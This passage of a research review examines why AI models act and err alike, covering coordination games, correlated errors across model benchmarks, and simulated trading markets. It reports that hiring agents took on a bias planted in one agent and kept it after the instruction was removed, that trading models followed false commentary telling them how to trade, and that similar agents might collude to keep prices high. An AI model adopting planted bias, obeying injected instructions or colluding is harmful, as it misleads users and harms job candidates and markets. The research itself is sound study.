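These are equal at p = 0.8, so at the mixed equilibrium each player makes A 80% of the time. They then make the same item 68% of the time, down from 100% if both ignored the competition. The total value of the different items they produce averages 3.6, compared with 3 if both always make A. It would be highest, at 3.8, if each made A 60% of the time. Competition therefore makes the players less alike, but they still make the same item more often than would maximize total value. Raghavan proves that both results hold much more generally, and that adding players makes the equilibrium more varied.

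In an experiment, six small language models played a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Players who gave the same valid answer split the point. They could adjust their *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With no competitors, the best temperature was zero. With more players, a higher temperature led to better scores, even though it produced more invalid answers.

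The best model also depended on the number of competitors. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough competitors, Phi-3.5 earned more, and most players who could choose between the two did better by picking it. At high temperatures, Llama 3.1's extra variety came mostly from invalid answers, while Phi-3.5 could produce many different valid ones.

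The most accurate model lost because "accurate" described only its first choice. Raghavan also proves that a perfect tool, which ranks every answer correctly by value, can always keep the whole market, whatever tools compete with it. Its users can still produce different things by choosing at random among its good answers. A model that is more capable in the sense of ranking all answers better would make variety easier to achieve.

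Changing the prompt affected the answers less than changing the model did. Raghavan tried 11 prompts at three temperatures for each model, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. When a program grouped the results by how they ranked the answers, it produced six groups, one for each model.

### When it pays to match

Sometimes agents do best by making the same choice, such as driving on the same side of the road or using the same file format. Several conventions may work equally well, so an agent can be good at the task and still not know which one to choose. If two agents face n equally good options and have no way to tell the options apart, the highest chance of matching that either agent can guarantee is 1/n. To do better, they need a shared history, a signal or an option that stands out to both of them.

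Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well language models and people do this. They asked 16 models and 301 people for examples from 12 categories, such as a city or a colour. Some participants just had to give a valid answer, some got a reward for matching another participant, and some got a reward for differing. These were the agreement rates:

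| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The models were better than people at giving matching answers but worse at giving different ones. They also changed their answers in similar ways when the rewards changed. Their answer was "1" about 6% of the time when they were asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match. Neither a shared default answer nor a uniquely best option can explain this correlated behaviour, since any number would work if both agents chose it.

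The models had trouble differing even though they could think of enough different answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature also helped copies differ, but it made them worse at matching.

Some of the stronger models adapted well to both tasks. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time when the task rewarded matching and 12% when it rewarded differing. Copies of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed 75% and 42% of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed more than 90% of the time in both tasks. This suggests that more capable models may become better at matching or differing as the task requires, though the study did not test whether this ability increases with capability.

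Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, found a similar divide. They told each of 13 models that it was playing a single round against a copy of itself. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best, with zero for the benchmark Nash equilibrium. In games where players had to choose different actions to score well, several smaller models scored below −0.5, meaning their copies kept making the same choice. Two frontier models did much better, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring at least 0.86.

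It is unclear how the frontier models managed this. The study ran the copies as "Player 1" and "Player 2", labels that would let them follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". But Sinishaw and colleagues also say the copies had no player number to break the tie. Among the smaller models, size did not predict success, and none was consistently good in both two-player and team games.

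### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Being alike can also help agents whose interests partly conflict. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, which pays 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose the other player will make the same choice as you with probability m, whichever choice you make. Your expected points are then

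cooperate: 3m
defect: m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating looks better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. At m = 0.9, it gives 2.7 points, compared with 1.4 for defecting.

A high agreement rate isn't enough to satisfy this condition. Two agents that always defect agree every time, but if either of them cooperated, the other would still defect. If the other player cooperates with probability *a* when you cooperate and *b* when you defect, cooperating looks better only if 3*a* is greater than 1 + 4*b*. This can't happen when *a* and *b* are equal, so the two choices have to be correlated.

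The main objection is that your cooperation would be evidence that the other player will cooperate, but would not cause it to. The other player chooses without seeing your choice, so you cannot change what it does, and defecting earns you more points whatever it does. Philosophers have long debated a similar question in *Newcomb's problem*, in which a very reliable predictor has already put money in a box, or left it empty, based on a forecast of what you will do.

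*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) avoids this dispute by focusing on the agents' designers. Each designer submits a policy, and each agent then sees a number that shows how different the two policies are. Changing a policy also changes this number, so a designer's choice can cause the other agent to act differently.

In their example, the payoffs are the same as above, except that a lone defector gets 4 points. Each designer sets a threshold for their agent. The agent sees a difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that difference is no higher than its own threshold.

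If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the agents always cooperate. Suppose one designer lowers the threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. That agent now defects 20% of the time, which gains it 0.2 points on average. But the policies have become less similar, so the other agent defects 10% of the time, and the first agent loses 0.3 points as a result. The designer ends up worse off, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, and similarity alone does not determine which one the agents reach.

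Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks on a more complex version of the game. In all 26 runs with ordinary training, the agents ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the agents were first trained to do well against both copies of themselves and random opponents. In 26 of those 28 runs, they ended up partly cooperating.

This kind of cooperation depends on reliable information about how similar the agents are. It may also harm outsiders, for example if two sellers use it to keep prices high.

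### Copying each other

In the games above, agents act alike because they reason alike or because they do better when their actions match. Agents that discuss a task can also become alike by adopting each other's views, even when those views are wrong.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that wrote and reviewed code, assessed job applicants or reviewed scientific papers. The agents had different roles, such as checking code for security or for readability. They gave scores over five rounds and saw the group's feedback between rounds. In most settings, the variance of their scores fell by half or more. Their average score also tended to move towards one end of the scale and to change less with each round.

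Falling variance alone doesn't show that agents are copying. Reviewers who notice different things should give more similar scores once they share what they found. The bounded scale could also explain some of the fall, because scores have less room to vary when the average is near the top or bottom.

The hiring experiment gives clearer evidence. For each of 200 job and résumé pairs, Ganesh and colleagues made 40 versions of the résumé representing different genders and ethnicities. They then told one agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other agents' scores became biased too, and the bias remained after the researchers removed the instruction. The other agents had learned nothing new about how well the candidates could do the job, so better judgement cannot explain the change.

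This result complicates the test for copying suggested at the start of the report, that similarity should fade once agents can no longer see each other's choices. The source of the bias was gone, but the agents it had influenced were still in the group and could keep reinforcing one another.

In the code experiment, the groups reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But in code that the reviewers considered ready to use, some types of flaw became more common over the rounds. In the peer-review experiment, which used 1,950 conference submissions, the gap in average scores between research areas widened.

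Ganesh and colleagues tried two ways of making the agents more varied. When they repeated each task with different random seeds, individual scores and programs changed but the overall patterns remained. Even with different models in a group, some types of security flaw still became more common, bias still spread between hiring agents, and the gaps between research areas still widened.

The researchers attribute the failure of mixed groups to weaknesses shared by models from different developers. This plausibly explains the security flaws, since separate models may overlook the same ones. It does not explain the spread of bias in hiring, because the researchers deliberately introduced that bias through a single agent. The bias must have spread to the other models through their discussion.

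## Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Choosing the best actions cannot explain why models share mistakes, such as the security flaws that groups of different models missed. If mistakes become more alike as models improve, capable agents could fail together for reasons unrelated to the number of good actions.

### Measuring agreement beyond accuracy

Raw agreement cannot test this, since accurate models agree mostly by being right. *Error consistency* corrects for accuracy. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

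error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the share of questions they would both get right or both get wrong by chance is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). For two models at 90%, that is 0.82. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of zero means no more overlap than chance, and a score of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

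Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives, so two models that fail on the same questions but never give the same wrong answer still score 1. Goel and colleagues developed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. It keeps the formula above but redefines both quantities. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For questions with k options, the expected value becomes

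expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The last term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models at 60% on ten-option questions, expected agreement is 0.38. If they actually agree 60% of the time, their CAPA is 0.36.

Because CAPA uses the probabilities models assign to each answer, it can rise when models become more confident as well as when their answers become more similar. Two identical models score 1 if they are certain of every answer, but only 0.25 on four-option questions if they always split their probability evenly between the right answer and one wrong answer.

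### The trend with capability

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, most of them released in 2023 or 2024, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They tested the models on 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, and on 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group.

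Average CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both sets of questions, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the reasoning tasks. Error consistency also rose, as did a version of CAPA that counts only each model's top answer, so the models' growing confidence cannot fully explain the trend.

The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. In one comparison of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the CAPA between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. Between Falcon3 and Mistral, the values were 0.02 and 0.16.

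Goel and colleagues also tested a Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture most language models use. After instruction tuning, its CAPA with Llama and Mistral was only about 0.06, well below the 0.16 to 0.17 between transformers from different developers. They concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, but these figures are less clear-cut.

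They checked whether hard questions explained the result by grouping questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, rising slightly for the hardest questions, which is some evidence that difficulty does not create all of the similarity. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so the check does not show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally difficult questions.

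### Agreement on wrong answers

A simpler approach is to take the questions that two models both get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM the figures were 60% and 33%.

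Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs shared the most wrong answers. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes after the regression had accounted for these links. The regression's coefficients imply the following differences from a pair of average accuracy, with everything else equal:

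| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |
| One above and one below | −2.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation below average | −0.4 points | −8.3 points |

On HELM, models share more mistakes as accuracy rises, over the whole range. On Hugging Face, pairs of weak models agree on their mistakes about as often as pairs of average models do, and the increase appears only among the better models.

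The controls are also imperfect. HELM includes many proprietary models whose architecture is secret, so the regression on HELM could control only for the company. This can miss a common origin between models from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

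This is strong evidence that these models shared wrong answers, but the two studies don't independently confirm the trend because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard and many of the same models.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Some apparent mistakes are scoring errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a 2026 audit of agreement between models, describes a science question for which the official answer was B but all four models tested chose D. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

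A few such questions can produce a strong trend. Suppose 2% of the questions on a four-option test have a wrong answer marked as correct. Two independent models take the test, and each picks at random among the wrong options when it doesn't pick the right one.

| True accuracy of each model | Agreement when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 35% |
| 85% | 55% |
| 95% | 87% |

Better models make fewer real mistakes, so correct answers that were marked wrong make up a larger share of their recorded mistakes.

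Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers defined a model's error as its rating minus a person's. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. But both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating affects both. Suppose the human ratings had errors with a standard deviation of 1. Two models whose own errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 2, would then show a correlation of 0.2, while two better models with a standard deviation of 0.5 would show 0.8.

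### When hard questions look like shared mistakes

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the null model behind both measures, which adjusts only for accuracy and so treats every question as equally hard. If some questions are harder than others, models will tend to fail on the same ones even if nothing connects the models.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models always get the easy ones right, and each has an independent 50% chance on every hard one. Both models have an accuracy of 75%, so the expected overlap is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. The actual overlap is 0.75, because the models agree on all the easy questions and, on average, half of the hard ones. Error consistency is therefore (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or 0.33, even though the models are independent given each question's difficulty.

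The same effect can create a trend with capability, in either direction:

| Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 0.11 |

Models that guess at every question show no overlap beyond chance. As they learn the easy questions, they start to succeed and fail on the same questions. The overlap then shrinks as they learn the hard ones too. A study whose weakest models are close to guessing could therefore find that overlap rises with capability, even if the models are entirely independent.

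Looking only at questions that both models get wrong avoids this problem, but as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In the earlier example with actions worth 10, 9, 8 and 5, two independent agents that both missed the best action chose the same wrong one 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate on HELM. Better models may also rule out implausible options more reliably, leaving only the tempting one when they make a mistake.

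Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with item response theory, a method that exam designers use. It predicts the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted this formula separately to each answer option, counting a model as correct when it chose a right option or rejected a wrong one, so the method allows for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. They then subtracted the predictions from the actual results and measured the correlation in the differences.

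One analysis used 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. When every item was assigned the same difficulty, the models' results were strongly correlated. When difficulty could vary between items, the correlations shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

### When shared mistakes look like hard questions

The method had no outside information about difficulty. It inferred that a question was hard when many models got it wrong, which would also happen if the models shared a misconception. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models were nearly independent.

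Suppose ten models learned chemistry from the same faulty textbook and all miss the same question. An analyst who has only those ten will estimate that the question is very hard, and its difficulty will seem to explain why they all missed it. If the analyst adds ten models that learned from a better book and get the question right, difficulty no longer fully explains the first ten models' shared error.

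Fitting a difficulty to each question makes the leftover errors on that question roughly cancel out across all the models. The average correlation between models then has to be near zero or slightly negative, whatever caused them to fail together. The method can still show that some models are more alike than others, but only if the set also includes less similar models.

Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models on HELM. When they analysed those models alone, the correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, correlations among the OpenAI models emerged. They found the same with 40 random forests (a standard type of prediction program) trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The forests seemed unrelated until they added other types of program to the analysis.

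A richer null model does not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of results, some null model can explain the results as independent. In the extreme case, the null model gives each model a success probability of 0 or 1 on each question to match what happened. The analyst therefore has to decide which similarities to treat as expected. Shared difficulty seems reasonable to remove, but if a question is difficult only because every developer used the same faulty source, removing its difficulty also removes the similarity the analyst was looking for.

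For HELM, a single scale of ability described the models well, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the models were independent or because they were too alike for anything else to show. The Hugging Face models were more varied, and the result was clearer. They fell into two clusters that matched neither accuracy nor strength in particular subjects, but seemed to follow who had made the models and how. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models. This is evidence for the effect of common origins, but it does not show whether shared mistakes increase with capability.

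### Judging difficulty from people

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with questions that 100 people had each answered. The task was to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority's answer counted as correct, and difficulty was measured by how much the 100 people disagreed.

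Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 of these questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which comes to about 2.2 here. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected from independent models.

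Question difficulty explained little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, about 22 percentage points below the accuracy of independent voters in Kohli's simulation. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when the questions were divided more finely by difficulty.

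This weakens but does not refute the view that shared errors are just an effect of hard questions. Disagreement among people shows that a sentence is ambiguous to people, but a question that people find easy can still be hard for a language model. Kohli's data also suggest that the models share a bias toward answering "contradiction". That was the correct answer for 16.5% of the questions, but when all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were "contradiction" answers that most people did not give.

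### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in the studies by Goel and Kim date from late 2024, but more recent models still fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or about 5%. Chen had predicted 2% from how often pairs of models failed together. Some of the 17 problems may have been flawed, or the automatic grader may have misread correct answers to them.

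Chen's results also show how much test format matters. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will usually be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that none of the models can really answer.

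The multiple-choice format can also make models' errors more similar. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model. After Ali corrected for this preference, little pattern remained. This fits the view that model ability and question difficulty explain most shared errors, but the 24 models may have been too similar to reveal other patterns.

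*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though on 98.4% of questions at least one model chose the right answer.

These results show that recent models share mistakes, but they do not test whether stronger models share more than weaker ones do. The evidence for that trend still comes from the older models.

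### More correlated does not mean more frequent

Even if errors do become more correlated, shared mistakes can become rarer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two models that judge whether false claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a share e₁ and e₂ of the claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

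P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

If two models each have an error rate of 40% and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong 21% of the time. If the error rates fall to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong only 5.5% of the time. But the second model is no better at catching the first one's mistakes, since it is right in 45% of those cases, down from 48%.

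The formula also shows why mixing models from different developers may help less than people hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

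In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, accuracy mattered more than diversity. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest models, which were individually the most accurate but more correlated with each other than a random selection of models.

### Where shared mistakes could come from

Two ideal forecasters can make the same errors about events that depend on chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, both will give heads a 70% chance, and both will be off by the same amount whenever it lands tails. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation would remain if the models were ideal forecasters, because they were all predicting the same uncertain events. People's forecasts contain more individual noise,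 which lowers the correlation between their errors.

When a question has a knowable answer and is scored correctly, models that give the same wrong answer must agree for some reason other than success at the task. Common training data is an obvious candidate. As the earlier examples showed, if mistakes unique to each model decline faster than shared ones, errors become more correlated even if the models pick up no new mistakes in common.

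A tempting wrong option could lead models to make the same mistake even if they were trained on separate data. Comparing their mistakes with people's would help show whether this is the cause. If people who get a question wrong mostly choose the same option as the models, the question is probably misleading. If only the models choose it, the cause is more likely to be how developers train them.

Models may also share a *proxy*, a measurable goal that stands in for the real one. Predicting text is one such proxy, and text often repeats popular misconceptions. If 70% of the pages that discuss a question give the same wrong answer, a perfect predictor of those pages will give that answer the highest probability. Training on people's preferences could have a similar effect if raters tend to prefer a confident, familiar answer to a correct one.

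In that case, a version of the optimality argument would also apply to mistakes. As models got better at satisfying the same proxy, they would choose from fewer answers and increasingly agree on wrong ones. Their shared mistakes would look optimal if the answers were scored on the proxy instead of the truth. The experiments on shared errors score models only on the truth, so they can't distinguish this cause from shared data.

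## Correlated trading agents and their effect on a market

Shared mistakes and habits do the most damage where agents' actions add up. In a market, one trader's needless purchase can cancel out another's needless sale, but not if all the traders make the same needless trade. Ross and colleagues' study of simulated traders is the most direct test so far of whether more capable models are more likely to make the same needless trades.

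### Two parts of a trade

Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100. A good trader buys it, which pushes the price towards its true value. The same trader might also buy a little more because the price rose yesterday, or a little less because cash is running low. Ross and colleagues separate these influences by writing each order as

order = b × gap + remainder

The gap is the true value minus the price, and b is how strongly the trader responds to it. Fitting a straight line to each model's orders gives an estimate of b. The remainder is the difference between each order and the line, whether or not that difference was sensible.

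In their model, the price moves in proportion to the average order, so the danger depends on how much the average remainder varies. Suppose there are N traders, each remainder has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. Their covariance is then ρσ². The variance of the sum contains one variance for each trader and one covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(sum) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

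Dividing by N² gives

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders join, because their individual differences cancel out. The second term does not contain N, so it sets a floor however many traders join. If every trader buys one extra share after a price rise, the average trader buys one extra share whether there are ten traders or ten million.

Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. With those values, the variance of the average remainder is:

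| Number of traders | ρ = 0.48 | Independent traders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

With 100 traders, the sum contains 100 variances totaling 2.1 and 9,900 covariances totaling 99, so nearly all the variation comes from what the traders share. Averaging over even an unlimited number of these traders would reduce the variation no more than averaging over about two independent ones.

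### Does the correlation rise with capability?

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, price volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five responses to each scenario, removed the effect of the gap, and correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

They then used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from the two models' average capability and whether they came from the same company:

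| Measure of capability | Variation explained (R²) | p-value for capability | p-value for shared company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating from people's votes | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| Score on the MMLU-Pro exam | 0.580 | below 0.001 | 0.28 |

Pairs of more capable models had more correlated remainders on both measures. Whether the two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the correlation.

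The p-values for capability are too low because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect all six. In the extreme case, where the pairs differ only because each model has its own tendency to move with the others, the 21 pairs contain no more information than seven data points, and the same R² values would give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.05.

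The choice of models also affects the results. Ross and colleagues describe a panel of seven models but list capability scores for eight. Six of the eight score between 72% and 88% on MMLU-Pro and the other two score about 35%, so the MMLU-Pro trend depends heavily on those two. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, has the third-highest Elo rating on the list, so it counts as weak in the MMLU-Pro regression but strong in the Elo regression.

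The result for shared companies is even weaker. The eight models come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect, and Kim and colleagues found one when they compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models.

Ross and colleagues also drew random groups of two to eight models and found that the variance of the group's average closely followed the formula. This mainly confirms the algebra. The same model could appear more than once in a group, and a model is perfectly correlated with itself, so even seven independent models would have a floor of one-seventh of the single-model variance, or 0.003. The measured floor is well above that, but the exercise cannot show whether a model outside these seven would behave like them.

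### Less noise also raises correlation

If the trend is real, it could still come from stronger models answering more consistently, because removing private noise raises the correlation even when the models' shared habits stay the same. The floor is the variance of the part of the remainder that the models share.

| | Shared variance | Private variance | Correlation | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
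| Weaker models | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Stronger models with less noise | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.67 | 0.010 |
| Stronger models with less noise and weaker shared habits | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.006 |

The correlation doubles in the second row, but the floor stays the same. The third row has the highest correlation and the lowest floor. A rise in correlation therefore doesn't show that more capable models make a market riskier. Ross and colleagues recognise that the floor depends on both the correlation and the variance, but their regressions predict only the correlation, and they give one floor for the whole panel. Repeating the regressions with covariance instead of correlation would test their claim more directly.

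Averaging five responses also reduces the noise that real traders would have. If the shared variance is 0.010 and a single response has a noise variance of 0.020, two individual orders have a correlation of 0.33, but averages of five have a correlation of 0.71. The floor is the same in both cases. The correlation of 0.48 is therefore probably too high for traders that each decide once.

### A shared remainder need not be a shared mistake

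Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the gap, so the remainder still contains the models' responses to the price trend, volatility and analysts' views. If analysts' views carry real information, good traders should all buy more when the analysts are optimistic, and their remainders would then be correlated because they were trading well.

A straight line can also miss part of how traders respond to the gap itself. Suppose every trader buys or sells one share per dollar of gap, up to a limit of ten shares. For gaps of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 dollars, the orders are −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.6, so it predicts 6 shares at a gap of $10 and 12 at a gap of $20, which leaves remainders of +4 and −2. Every trader has the same remainders, so their remainders have a correlation of 1 even though the traders responded only to the gap.

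The experiment is therefore good evidence of correlated behaviour but only weak evidence of correlated errors. It also can't show whether the optimality argument or shared training explains the correlation, since either would lead stronger models to respond to the same cues in the same way. Removing each model's response to all four cues would show how much of the correlation comes from the models using those cues similarly. To tell whether that use was sensible, a researcher would also need to know what an ideal trader would have done.

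### Trading on true and false information

Ross and colleagues next put models into a 100-round simulated market for a single share. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. The models received a noisy estimate of this value. They traded alongside noise traders, who placed random orders, and a market maker, a dealer always willing to buy or sell.

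The more of the traders were models, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When models made up all the traders, these were the results:

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Order size per unit of gap | Average distance from true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The model with the highest exam score was the worst at keeping the price accurate, because it traded most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this result shows that a general test score can be a poor guide to performance on a particular objective.

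In another experiment, every trader read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and general, the models still priced the share better than noise traders did. When all eight pieces falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one, the average pricing error with only model traders in the market rose to between five and seven times its level with only noise traders. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's then pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of their orders under the mixed commentary.

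This experiment shows that a shared source of false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. It is weak evidence about capability or similarity between models, because traders with nothing else in common would also sell together if they all believed the same false report. The commentary also told the agents how to trade, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed its instructions.

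The market experiments also did not vary how correlated the traders were. Each run used copies of one model, and the runs differed in how many noise traders those copies replaced. Replacing a noise trader with a model changes the trader's skill, information and correlation with the others at once. A better test would compare groups with equal skill but different correlation, for instance by giving half the traders commentary that overstated the value and the other half commentary that understated it. Each trader would be just as misinformed, but many of their errors would cancel out.

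Some of the correlation came from the design of the market. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all traders and a private part. They report that the part shared by all traders arose mainly because they started with the same cash and shares, and so reached their limits at similar times. Mixing model families would not remove this part. If the three parts had variances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, two traders from the same family would have a correlation of 0.6, and two from different families would still have a correlation of 0.3.

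Newer models from different developers can also react alike to a false report. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three sold their entire holding after a single fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided as these models did, the headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. A rule that froze orders without waiting for the model, together with strict loss limits outside the model, prevented the crash.

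### Better traders and smaller bubbles

If traders become alike by finding the right price, their similarity can make a market calmer. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Trading* with a classic experiment in which human traders tend to create bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units. A share's fundamental value is also 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as cash.

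Each model traded in markets made up of 20 copies of itself. The table shows how far prices were from 14 and how much the copies' wealth varied.

| Traders | Mean squared pricing error | Variance of portfolio value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 46 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 50 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 30 |

The average price in 19 human markets had an error of 430. The two models that priced the share best also had the least variation between copies, as expected from the optimality argument. But low variation did not always mean accurate pricing. GPT-3.5 priced the share worst and had the third-least variation, with its copies driving the price steadily upwards together.

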